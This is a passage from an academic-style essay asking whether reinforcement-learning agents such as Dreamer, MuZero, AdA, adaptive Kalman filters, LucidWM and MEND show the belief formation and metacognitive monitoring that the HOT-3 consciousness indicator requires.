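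For DreamerV2 and PlaNet, the second explanation is much better supported. With a large ordinary buffer, DreamerV2 predicted about 2.5 points at the first target, and the true reward at the second was 2, so staying with the first target was reasonable by its own estimate. With a small buffer, it had the first target right but had forgotten that the second gave any reward. Changing only the buffer corrected the predictions, and the behaviour changed to match. PlaNet is an especially clear case because it chooses actions by searching its model and has no trained policy that could become outdated. The devaluation hadn't worked, so a failed test was not evidence of habit, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues warn about animals.

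The first explanation fits MuZero better, though nobody has published a reward map for it. Wan and colleagues' grid agent had an accurate model but did not update all its values, which shows that an agent can know about a change and still not act on it in other places. MuZero has a version of the same fault. DreamerV3 is another example, because it forgot skills while its world model still held the information it needed, and ordinary training in imagination could not restore them. So the training that links a Dreamer agent's model to its actions can fail.

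The underlying problem is that a neural network uses the same weights for many facts, so when it learns that one target gives less reward, it may lose what it had learned about the other. A woman who hears that her local bakery has closed still remembers where the supermarket is. The slowness of gradient descent, which trains networks through small weight adjustments, seems a weaker explanation, because the slowed planner on the grid learned at a tenth of the usual speed and still had no regret.

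Dung adopts an account of belief from Newen and Starzak that requires a system to group new information by the thing or situation it concerns. Ordinary replay doesn't do this, but the buffer that forgets locally and the split reward predictor do, and both make the agent adaptive. This seems to be good evidence that the requirement identifies a real difference between agents. But researchers had to add the grouping, and in each case they chose a form that suited the change they planned to make to the reward.

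Even the agents that pass adapt more slowly than a rat. In LoCA, agents get a long phase of further training, during which DreamerV2 keeps training its policy on experience simulated by its model. A moderately trained rat presses less in its first test after the devaluation. A Dreamer agent with fixed weights would fail however good its model was. An overtrained rat fails too, but psychologists conclude only that this one action has become a habit, and the rat presumably still does other things because of the results it expects.

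These results concern an agent's knowledge of rewards, not its beliefs about the state. In the LoCA tests the agent can see where it is, whether on the grid, in the valley or in the image of the arm, and has to revise the reward it expects at a goal. An agent could fail every test and still have an excellent estimate of the state of a door it can't see. Failing LoCA therefore counts against an agent on the first half of HOT-3, not the second. The results also depend on where the agent stores its knowledge of rewards. All the agents that failed stored it in weights or tables that change only through training. An agent that stored it in fast-changing activity, as Mikulik and colleagues' networks did with payout rates, could revise it without further training.

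## Agents trained on many tasks: does breadth make the belief system general?

The agents that failed van Seijen and colleagues' test needed further training before they could act on a changed reward. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) can work out the rules of a very wide range of unfamiliar games, each in a few minutes and with its weights fixed, because it keeps what it finds out in its memory. HOT-3 requires a "general" system for forming beliefs, so AdA is a good case for asking whether training on many tasks produces one.

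### Games with hidden rules

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world where a program generates the tasks. A task combines a layout of floors and objects with a goal and a set of rules. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The agent sees the world in first person, receives the goal in coded form, and earns reward only while it meets that goal.

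In XLand 2.0, the program can hide a whole rule, one of the objects in it, or the relation the objects must be in for the rule to take effect. If the goal is to hold a purple cube and there isn't one, the agent has to find out which objects combine to make one, and a wrong combination may use up an object it needs. XLand 2.0 allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the main single-player agent trained on a pool of 25 billion.

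Each attempt at a task, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The objects then go back to their starting places, but the agent keeps its memory. During training, AdA had one to six trials at each task before the program cleared its memory and gave it a new one. Mikulik and colleagues trained their slot-machine players in much the same way. An agent trained over a series of trials can learn to spend the early ones finding out the rules and the later ones using them.

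AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a network that stores its activity from earlier steps and, at each new step, uses the stored items most relevant to that step. The single-player agent's memory covers up to 1,800 steps, or four minutes of play. An ordinary recurrent network of the same total size did not adapt, but one that could also retrieve 64 stored states made up most of the difference. AdA's memory is therefore more like a set of notes than the single probability that the tiger agent stores.

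AdA's learning algorithm, Muesli, trains a model to predict rewards, values and policies up to four steps ahead. Like MuZero's model, it does not predict images. Unlike MuZero, AdA takes its actions directly from its policy, without searching first.

### How fast AdA adapts

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks outside its training set. They compared its score in the last trial with the score it could reach after extra training on the same tasks. AdA did better on over 80% of the tasks when it had more trials, and the second trial brought an especially large gain. It kept improving up to 13 trials, although it had trained with at most six. After training with up to 24 trials and a longer memory, it could keep improving in episodes longer than half an hour.

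The researchers designed 30 tasks by hand to compare AdA with people. Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players' did, especially over the first few trials. This comparison is more about how quickly they improved than how skilled they were. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also plotted each group's results relative to its own best. The tasks were new to AdA, but it had practised for billions of steps in the same world with the same kinds of rule.

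AdA could not use one object as a tool to move another, though people could. This situation is extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved some tasks that people failed, probably because those tasks needed very precise control.

Bauer and colleagues describe AdA's early trials as "hypothesis-driven exploration". In one task it tries different pairs of objects until it finds the solution or reaches a dead end, and in later trials it collects the right objects more efficiently. The later trials are good evidence that AdA remembers what worked. The early trials are weaker evidence that it forms hypotheses, because an agent that had only learned to try untested pairs would behave the same way. But even that agent would need a record of which pairs it had tried and what happened, and such a record is an estimate of a hidden fact, revised in response to evidence.

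In another experiment, a better-trained agent controlled AdA's player for the first trial while AdA received the images. AdA then scored higher than it did without the demonstration, though it could not reproduce the demonstration perfectly. Its training had not included demonstrations. AdA can evidently use some information produced by another agent's actions.

### What the consciousness report assessed

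Butlin and colleagues used AdA as one of three case studies for their indicators of agency and embodiment. The others were a system that controls a virtual rodent's body and PaLM-E, a language model that takes in images and directs robots. The researchers concluded that the case studies did not show that any existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness.

AdA's ability to pursue a different goal in each task strengthens the case that it satisfies AE-1, the indicator for agency. But even the model-free vacuum counts as an agent, so the case study leaves open whether AdA's beliefs, if it has any, belong to a general system, as HOT-3 requires.

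Another part of the 2023 report suggests why AdA's performance cannot settle this by itself. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed that consciousness in animals is marked by "unlimited associative learning", the capacity to learn about new and compound stimuli and quickly change the value given to them. AdA's adaptation resembles this capacity in some ways. Butlin and colleagues leave it off their list, partly because an AI system might achieve it by a different route from animals. By the same reasoning, an agent might succeed at many tasks without the connected system of beliefs that allows a person to do so.

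### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

There is a mathematical argument that breadth requires knowledge of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can question it can reconstruct how its world works. By a world model they mean an estimate of T from the tiger problem, the probability of each next state for every state and action. The proof makes these assumptions:

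- The world has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the true state at every step and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent receives a goal, which is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n.
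- For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.5, it succeeds at least half as often.

The proof does not depend on how the agent works or how it learned. It consists of a procedure for questioning the agent.

Suppose the kitchen now has an automatic door that opens on 70% of attempts, and a researcher wants to infer this figure from the vacuum's choices alone. She gives the vacuum a goal it can reach in two ways. It can beep and then get through the door at most k times in ten attempts, or flash its light and then get through more than k times. Its first action, the beep or the flash, commits it to one of these options before it has tried the door.

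| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Flash |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Flash |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Beep |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Beep |

The researcher raises k from 0 until the first beep. The best possible agent switches at 7, which gives an estimate of 7 out of 10, or 0.7. With only ten attempts the estimate is rough, because any probability from about 0.65 to 0.74 would also produce a switch at 7. With a hundred attempts, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is much more precise. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state gives the whole model.

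A less reliable agent may switch in the wrong place, but not by much. If δ is 0.5, it can take the worse bet only when that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In the table this is true for k = 6 and k = 7, so the first beep comes at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. In general, the difference between the estimate P̂ and the true probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

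Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21 because the goal includes the opening action and two sub-goals per attempt. For the kitchen door and δ = 0.5, the maximum error is about 0.20 at depth 21 and 0.06 at depth 201. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one on goals up to depth 2,001, it must still give the door's probability to within 0.05.

The result depends on planning over many steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need a world model to be perfect at goals it must reach in the next step. For example, if all actions have the same chance of leading to the kitchen, they are equally good, so the agent's choices don't depend on what that chance is.

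They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals built from up to 50 repetitions, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. But the agents had learned an explicit model and used it to plan, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, without testing whether an agent trained without an explicit model learns one anyway.

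### Does the agent use the model?

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees everything, but AdA and most of the agents considered so far do not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that have incomplete observations or sometimes choose at random. The extended theorem requires the agent to succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent, and it gives less accurate estimates for a given depth.

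The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blind robot vacuum could satisfy it by beeping or flashing and then driving around at random, trying the door whenever it happened to be in the right place. Because the goal has no time limit, the vacuum would reach it as often as any agent could. It might never find out that it had succeeded. Cifuentes explains that such an agent only needs to know which of the two bets is more likely to succeed. He adds that a penalty for taking longer might make the result false. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state, the agent would not need to know the world behind its observations.

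The blind vacuum has a model belief about how often the door opens, or at least information equivalent to one. It has no useful state belief, because it cannot tell which room it is in. The extended theorem therefore does not show that a general agent tracks hidden facts about its current situation.

A harder problem is that the researcher can recover a model whether or not the agent uses one. Richens and colleagues say that they prove the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it, and that they make no claim about what the agent knows. Their proof also needs much less breadth than the theorem's wording suggests. It uses about n goals for each probability, all of them near-identical bets on the same event. A vacuum could store a list that gives the answer "flash" for k up to 6 and "beep" from 7 upwards. The researcher would recover 0.7 from the list, although no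 part of the vacuum represents the door or uses the figure for anything else.

One reply is that nobody could build such a list for an agent that handled every goal. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. A network of limited size would have to work out its answers from something smaller, and a model of the world is the obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect a broadly capable agent to use a model, but it isn't part of the proof. Real agents also fail at many goals, and a collection of separate habits might be enough for the goals they do reach.

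The theorem also assumes a world that never changes, so it does not show that an agent would revise its model. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with changed environments takes more knowledge than reaching new goals. Suppose two lamps in the flat usually light up together. The vacuum can reach every goal if its model includes how often each on-off combination of the lamps follows each of its actions. If an electrician rewires one lamp, the model also needs to include whether that lamp was controlling the other.

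Strictly, the theorem does not cover AdA, because the rules of AdA's world differ from task to task and nobody has shown that its success rate stays above a fixed share of the best possible for every goal. The theorem still supports the weaker conclusion that if AdA does well at many long sequences of sub-goals, its choices must carry a good deal of information about the effects of its actions.

### Two readings of "general"

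Whether AdA's breadth counts towards HOT-3 depends on what "general" means. On the many-goals reading, one system must form the agent's beliefs and choose its actions for a wide variety of goals in one kind of world. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the paper on the first version of XLand, uses "general" in this sense. On the open reading, the system must be able to hold beliefs on any subject and use any of them to examine any other. The advocates of perceptual reality monitoring accept this strict standard for belief.

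| | Many-goals reading | Open reading |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as evidence | Success at new goals without further training | Use of a fact for a purpose other than the one that led the agent to learn it |
| AdA | Strong evidence, since it improved on over 80% of unseen tasks | Little evidence either way |
| Richens and colleagues' theorem | Supports it, if the world is fixed | Doesn't address it, because the list of states is fixed |

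The open reading requires that beliefs can be about any subject and that any belief can be combined with any other. A system can meet one requirement without the other. A vacuum with a planner and only three stored facts, about the door, its battery and the cat, could use each of them for any goal its owner set. It would meet the second requirement but not the first. AdA handles billions of tasks, but what it discovers in each may be available only for that task.

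AdA's training gives some reason to suspect this. The goal stays the same throughout the trials at a task, and the program then clears the memory. During training, AdA therefore never has to use a rule it discovered while pursuing one goal to achieve another. Suppose that, while trying to make a purple cube, it learns that a yellow sphere makes a black cube vanish. A person who had learned this and then had to get rid of a black cube would know to use a yellow sphere. AdA might also succeed, since it would have the relevant experience in memory and would receive the new goal, but its training never required this.

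Changing the goal between trials would test this directly, much like devaluing a rat's food. If AdA immediately used what it had already discovered to pursue the new goal, that would support the open reading better than success on many more tasks would. Researchers could also look for a representation of the rule in AdA's memory, alter that representation, and see whether AdA's choices changed under both goals.

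Breadth still matters, because a network that has to handle billions of tasks cannot store a separate solution for each. Bauer and colleagues found that agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and that the gap was wider for a larger network. This suggests that varied training produces skills that carry over, but these could be general skills such as exploring and moving objects, which an agent might have without being able to reuse particular facts.

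AdA also meets a condition on agency from Susan Hurley's 1998 book, which Butlin and colleagues discuss. Hurley requires that an agent's response to a stimulus depend on how its perceptions and beliefs relate to its intentions and desires, rather than being fixed. Whether AdA approaches a yellow sphere depends on its goal, the rules it can see and what happened in earlier trials. This is a modest form of holism, in which many things affect one decision. The stricter form also requires beliefs to affect one another.

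The requirement of unlimited subject matter seems easier to relax, for the same reason that the tiger agent's short list of states did not rule out its having beliefs. The ability to combine beliefs matters more, because without it an agent could keep separate estimates for every task and never use one to correct another. AdA is the strongest candidate among the learned agents considered so far on a many-goals reading, but its enormous number of tasks counts for much less on the open reading.

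### The four questions put to AdA

AdA very probably has a state that represents the world and changes with evidence. It acts differently after discovering a hidden rule, and its weights do not change between trials, so the discovery must be stored in its memory. But this evidence is behavioural and doesn't show how the memory encodes the rule.

AdA combines its information with a separate goal better than Dreamer or MuZero because it receives the goal as an input and can pursue a new one without retraining. The other two have their goals partly or wholly built into their weights. AdA may still process its observations differently depending on its goal, and it might keep only what matters for that goal.

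AdA's two kinds of information differ in whether they can serve other goals. The knowledge in its weights about moving around and handling objects serves a huge variety of goals, though only in XLand. A rule it discovers during a task serves one goal, and then the program erases it. Unlike a person or a rat, AdA cannot accumulate such discoveries over its lifetime.

AdA responds to gaps in its knowledge by experimenting in early trials and stopping once it finds a solution. The best slot-machine players do this too, without assessing whether their perceptions are reliable. XLand's images are always accurate, so learning to doubt them would not have helped AdA. During training, a program chose AdA's next tasks by estimating how far AdA fell short of the best possible play. One version of the estimate used the errors of AdA's own model, but AdA never received any of these estimates.

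## Agents that check the reliability of their own estimates

Unlike AdA in its games, robots have to work with sensors that drift, get dirty and break. The second half of HOT-3, the disposition to revise beliefs based on a monitor's output, concerns this kind of problem. Engineers have weighted sensor readings by their reliability since at least 1960, when Rudolf Kalman published what is now called the Kalman filter.

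### How a Kalman filter weighs a reading

Suppose the vacuum is driving towards a wall. From its last position and the turning of its wheels, it estimates that the wall is 10 centimetres away. This estimate has a variance of 4, which means that it is typically off by about 2 centimetres, the square root of 4. Then the distance sensor gives a reading of 15. The filter combines the two:

K = P / (P + R)

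new estimate = x + K(z − x)

new variance = (1 − K)P

x is the old estimate and P its variance, z is the reading, and R is the variance of the sensor's readings. K, the gain, determines how far the estimate moves towards the reading. If R is 1, the gain is 4/5, or 0.8, and the new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14. If R is 16, the gain is 4/20, or 0.2, and the new estimate is 11. The same reading moves the estimate by 4 centimetres or by 1, depending on how reliable the sensor is assumed to be. Precision is the inverse of variance, so this is an example of precision weighting.

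In the simplest version, an engineer measures R once and enters it as a constant. If jam gets on the sensor and its readings start to scatter, the filter keeps using R = 1 and still moves its estimate to 14. A fixed filter can help an agent a lot if the noise is the kind the engineer expected. When Le added random noise to the observations of a simulated four-legged robot, a Kalman filter raised the agent's reward well above what it earned without the filter, though not to the level it reached without noise. According to Le, the filter meets the indicators for embodiment and predictive coding, but none of the higher-order indicators.

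An adaptive filter estimates the sensor's noise variance, R, while it runs. If R and the variance of the filter's estimate, P, are right, the squared gap between reading and estimate should average P + R, which is 4 + 1 = 5. Suppose it has averaged 20 over the last fifty readings. If P is still 4, R must be about 16. The filter raises R to 16, the gain falls to 0.2, and the next reading of 15 moves the estimate only from 10 to 11.

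This calculation assumes that the sensor is causing the large gaps. The wheels could instead be slipping, in which case the vacuum should give the sensor more weight. With P = 19 and R = 1, the expected squared gap is also 20, but the gain is 0.95 and the new estimate is 14.75. More elaborate filters also use the order of the gaps, because the estimate swings back and forth when a bad sensor gets too much weight and lags behind when slipping wheels do.

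HOT-3 seems to require a more separate reliability check than either filter provides. Butlin and colleagues sketch a design in which one network produces perceptual representations and a second takes these as input and outputs a single probability that they are accurate. The second network could learn this by comparing input from two senses, or by checking whether a percept changes as it should when the agent moves. Without such checks, it could learn to predict the next percept and assign a low probability when its prediction is badly wrong, since noise and hallucinations tend to be harder to predict than real objects. In the vacuum, the second network would estimate how accurate the vacuum's own representation of the wall is, whereas the Kalman filter estimates only where the wall is and how noisy the sensor is.

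### The missing label in Dreamer

Perceptual reality monitoring theory is about telling perception apart from both imagination and noise, and Dreamer represents perceived and imagined states in the same format. The code comes from the encoder when the agent acts and from the dynamics predictor when it practises in imagination. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) calls the encoder's distribution the posterior and the predictor's distribution the prior. Either way, the actor and critic receive the memory and a list of discrete values of the same length, and nothing in this input is designed to show where the code came from.

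Dreamer keeps states inferred from observations separate from predicted ones because different parts of its code handle them. The part that interacts with the environment always calls the encoder, while the part that trains the actor calls the predictor.

The lack of a label marking states as real or imagined helps this kind of training. The actor can apply in the real world what it practised in imagination because the two kinds of state are interchangeable. If it had an extra input for "real" or "imagined", it would have practised almost entirely with the input set to "imagined" and might behave unpredictably when the input changed to "real". Training also reduces any accidental difference between the two kinds of state, because the world model's losses pull the predictor's and encoder's probabilities towards each other. A probe trained to distinguish imagined states from perceived ones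 would show how much difference remains.

The missing label would matter if observed and predicted codes were mixed while the agent was acting. Suppose the vacuum's camera drops frames, and an engineer has the dynamics predictor fill in the missing codes. The predictor gives a 70% chance that the kitchen door is open and samples "open". The actor then receives the same code as if the camera had clearly shown an open door, and it might drive straight at a closed one. A person walking through a dark house usually knows that she is picturing the hallway from memory and puts out a hand. Dreamer's memory could in principle register that the images have stopped, but it wasn't designed to, and its normal training would not teach it to.

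### Doubt that changes rewards or practice

Researchers have developed several ways to detect when a world model is unreliable. One common method trains several copies of the model, called an ensemble, on the same experience. Their predictions come to agree where the agent has plenty of experience and tend to differ where it has little. If five models all give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, the ensemble shows no uncertainty about the odds, even though the outcome is uncertain. If they give 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, they have not yet learned the odds. Only the disagreement measures the uncertainty that the agent could reduce by learning, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty.

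*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes four agents that use this signal in different ways:

- Plan2Explore adds the disagreement to the agent's reward, so that it seeks out places its model does not yet understand.
- MOPO subtracts it from the reward in imagined experience. If the model predicts 10 grams of dust in a rarely visited kitchen, the uncertainty is 4 and the penalty weight is 2, the kitchen counts as 10 − 2 × 4 = 2 grams, and the vacuum learns to prefer the bedroom's 4.
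- MOReL ends an imagined run when the model detects that it has gone beyond its data.
- MBPO uses the ensemble to decide how many steps of an imagined run the policy can safely learn from.

None of these methods changes what the agent takes to be true about its present surroundings. In MOPO, the model still predicts 10 grams in the kitchen, but the agent learns to avoid acting on that prediction. This caution is sensible, but it doesn't satisfy HOT-3, which requires doubt to change the belief.

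*Biased Dreams* reports that in Dreamer-type models, disagreement also picks up uncertainty about individual steps but not the error that builds up over a long imagined run. The paper found evidence that imagined runs drift towards familiar latent states, where the ensemble agrees again, even as they move further from what would really happen. A vacuum that imagined driving into an unknown cellar might drift into imagining its own hallway and become more confident.

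### An alarm for a changed world

Dreamer already calculates another possible signal, the gap between the code probabilities its model predicts and those it infers from the image. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, used this gap to detect when a trained DreamerV2 agent's world had changed. Their alarm stays silent as long as

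KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ q(z | h₀, x)]

Here q is the encoder's distribution, p is the predictor's, x is the image, h is the agent's memory and h₀ is an empty memory. The left side is the agent's surprise, or how far its prediction from memory was from what it inferred after seeing the image. The right side is a threshold that the model computes by taking the error of a prediction made without memory and subtracting the error of an inference from the image alone. In a familiar flat, the surprise might be 0.5 nats, the error without memory 6 and the error from the image alone 1. The threshold is then 5, so the agent raises no alarm. If someone rearranges the furniture, the surprise might rise to 8 and the error from the image alone to 3, while the error without memory stays at 6. The threshold then falls to 3, and the agent raises the alarm.

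The researchers trained agents on games and simulated robots, changed each environment, and recorded 300 episodes in each changed version. They compared their alarm with RIQN, an earlier method that uses an ensemble and needs tuning for each task. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen moment from the changed environment gets a higher score than one from the normal environment, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

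| Change | Average delay in steps | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more |
| Boxing: one of the boxer's arms is disabled | 52.6 | 0.71 |
| Walking robot: less friction | 17.3 | 0.96 |
| Four-legged robot: more damping in the joints | 112.9 | 0.51 |

The alarm went off in at most 1% of cases in unchanged environments, compared with 17 to 43% for RIQN on the four Atari games. The alarm was best at detecting immediately visible changes and did no better than chance when the four-legged robot's joints became stiffer.

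The alarm can also go off because the agent is inexperienced, even when the world has not changed. In one small maze, the researchers disabled the goal and checked whether the alarm went off when the agent reached it. Accuracy was 49%, partly because the agent had always started on one side of a door in training, and the alarm went off when the agent saw the other side. When the researchers trained the agent from both sides, accuracy rose to 91%.

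Zollicoffer and colleagues do not study how to respond to an alarm. They suggest stopping the agent so that a person can retrain it, or letting it adapt, but in their tests the agent carried on with the same policy. The alarm therefore does not change the agent's beliefs, its rewards or where it explores. It resembles the vacuum's reliability scores that go into a log file, except that a human operator might see the alarm.

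### Doubt that changes the estimate

Some more recent methods do let doubt change an internal estimate. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, build the doubt into the dynamics predictor. An ordinary Dreamer predictor gives probabilities for each code variable. Their version, LucidWM, gives an amount of evidence for each option, and the doubt is

u = 2 / (2 + S)

where S is the total evidence. Without evidence, the doubt is 1. Wen and colleagues show that the 1% of a uniform distribution in DreamerV3's predictions amounts to a doubt of 0.01, or 198 units of evidence, however unfamiliar the situation. LucidWM's training pulls the evidence towards zero unless the agent's real experience supports it.

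When an image arrives, LucidWM adds the image's evidence to the evidence behind its prediction. Suppose a code variable has two options, "open" and "shut", and the memory supplies 3 units of evidence for "open" and 1 for "shut". The model also starts with one unit for each option, so the probability of "open" is 4/6, or 67%. A clear image with 14 units for "shut" changes this to 4/20, or 20%. A blurred image with only 1 unit for "shut" changes it to 4/7, or 57%. The more evidence an image supplies, the more it moves the estimate, much as a precise reading does in a Kalman filter.

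The doubt also affects how much the agent learns from imagination. Each imagined step has a trust value close to 1 minus its doubt, and the trust after several steps is the product of their values. With a doubt of 0.1 at every step, the trust is 0.91 after one step and 0.39 after ten. As trust falls, training relies less on the imagined rewards and more on the critic's estimates.

To test the doubt signal, Wen and colleagues fed random actions to world models in imagination. With LucidWM built on DreamerV3, doubt rose by 30 to 133% on four tasks, while the same measure on an unmodified DreamerV3 stayed level or fell. Wen and colleagues also opened a wall in a maze onto a room the agent had never seen. The doubt signal distinguished the new room from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.96 across four types of world model. The entropy of the ordinary prediction, a standard measure of uncertainty,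 did this worse than chance in three of the four, because the unmodified models made confident predictions about the new room.

Wen and colleagues also let the doubt control behaviour. They repainted part of a dead end and ran the same trained agent through it twice, once with a rule that made it turn around when the doubt stayed high for three frames. With the rule, the agent reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. This is a single case, and turning around helped partly because the agent was in a dead end. If the goal had been behind the repainted walls, the rule could have kept the agent from reaching it.

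LucidWM is the strongest candidate so far for an agent with a doubt signal that changes its beliefs and choices, but the signal mostly measures doubt about the model's predictions. According to Wen and colleagues, "What the model observes should reduce its doubt and never raise it". If the memory has 10 units of evidence for "open" and the camera supplies 10 for "shut", the probability of each is 50%, yet the doubt falls from 0.17 to 0.09 because the total evidence has doubled. An agent that monitored its perceptions would treat this contradiction as a reason to doubt its camera or its memory. The repainted walls raised LucidWM's doubt because the agent had no experience of what follows from such a view, not because it doubted what its camera showed.

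*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) keeps the monitor separate from the model, which is closer to Butlin and colleagues' design. It leaves a trained world model unchanged and trains a second network, on real transitions only, to remove noise added to real next states. Given the present state and the world model's prediction of the next, the second network computes the direction and size of the correction needed to make the prediction a state that could really follow. The size of the correction serves as a measure of doubt, and the correction can also be applied to the prediction.

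On two simple navigation tasks, the network distinguished more accurate predictions from less accurate ones with an AUC of 0.80 and 0.69. Correcting the predictions reduced their error by 6.4% and 3.0%, and improved nearly all of them. The correction has to be repeated at every imagined step, because the benefit of a single correction soon disappears. Correction also cannot fix a prediction that is wrong but possible. If the world model predicts that the vacuum will be in the bedroom when it will be in the kitchen, and the vacuum could have reached either room, the second network has no basis for detecting the error.

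In MEND, a separate process evaluates one of the system's own representations and changes it, which is the structure that the second half of HOT-3 seems to require. But the representation is a prediction about the future, not a perception, and Alrasheed and colleagues did not test whether an agent would act better with the corrected states.

| Method | Source of the doubt | What the doubt changes |
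|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Kalman filter | Gaps between readings and estimates | The estimate of the present state |
| Plan2Explore | Disagreement in an ensemble | The reward, and so where the agent explores |
| MOPO | Uncertainty in an ensemble | The reward in imagined experience |
| MOReL, MBPO | Uncertainty in an ensemble | The length of imagined runs |
| Zollicoffer and colleagues' alarm | Gap between predicted and inferred codes | Nothing in the agent |
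| LucidWM | Lack of evidence for a prediction | The state estimate, learning from imagination, and some actions |
| MEND | A separate network | Predicted states |

### Is precision weighting metacognition?

The adaptive Kalman filter is the simplest method in the table that revises a belief about the present, so it is a good test case for whether weighting evidence by its reliability alone counts as metacognitive monitoring.

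An adaptive filter arguably performs the function the theory describes. R represents how far the agent's own readings can be trusted, and the filter revises R by comparing the readings with its predictions. When R rises from 1 to 16, the readings get less weight and the belief about the wall changes from 14 to 11. Butlin and colleagues also suggest training a monitor to use prediction errors as a cue to reliability, and the adaptive filter does this with simple arithmetic. They allow the monitor's output to act through a soft threshold, so a graded gain doesn't count against the filter.

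The higher-order state space theory of the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming gives this argument more support. It holds that awareness is a state in a generative model, a model of how one's perceptions come about. This state signals how probable it is that the perceptual system represents some content. If Fleming is right, metacognition is a kind of inference, so a filter that works by inference could still be metacognitive.

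The opposing argument is that R is just another fact about the world. A noisy sensor is a physical object, like a slippery floor, and the filter would use the same equations if the noise came from fog between the vacuum and the wall. Similarly, the tiger agent's 85% is how often growls come from the correct side, and nobody would say the agent is reflecting on its hearing when it multiplies by 0.85. On this view, a monitor must represent the agent's perceptions as perceptions, but the filter represents only distances and variances.

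A filter also discounts a reading differently from how people reject a perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the lines still look unequal to a person who has measured them and knows they are equal, so her perception and her belief are separate and can conflict. When the filter gives little weight to a reading of 15 centimetres, it moves its estimate to 11 and keeps no separate record that the wall appeared to be 15 centimetres away. HOT-3's "strong disposition" to believe what one perceives, which a person can resist, seems to require a perception that persists even when the person doesn't believe it.

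The objection that R is a fact about the world holds for a fixed filter, which never assesses anything while it runs. It is weaker for an adaptive filter, because the sensor belongs to the agent and a change in R, unlike a change in the agent's estimate of the wall, alters how the agent treats everything it senses through that sensor. But an adaptive filter that attributes every large gap to the sensor has not established that the sensor is at fault, because it never tests another explanation.

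A more convincing monitor would distinguish a fault in the agent from a change in the world. Suppose the vacuum's camera suddenly shows a dark shape in the hallway. If someone has moved a chair, the vacuum should update its map, but if the lens is smeared, it should keep its map and rely less on the camera. It could find out which by turning the camera, because a smear would move with the camera and a chair would not. An agent that did this and revised its belief accordingly would be judging its own perception in a sense that the filter does not. Zollicoffer and colleagues' tests included both visual noise and changes in friction, but the tests measured only whether the alarm went off, and the alarm gives the same signal for both.
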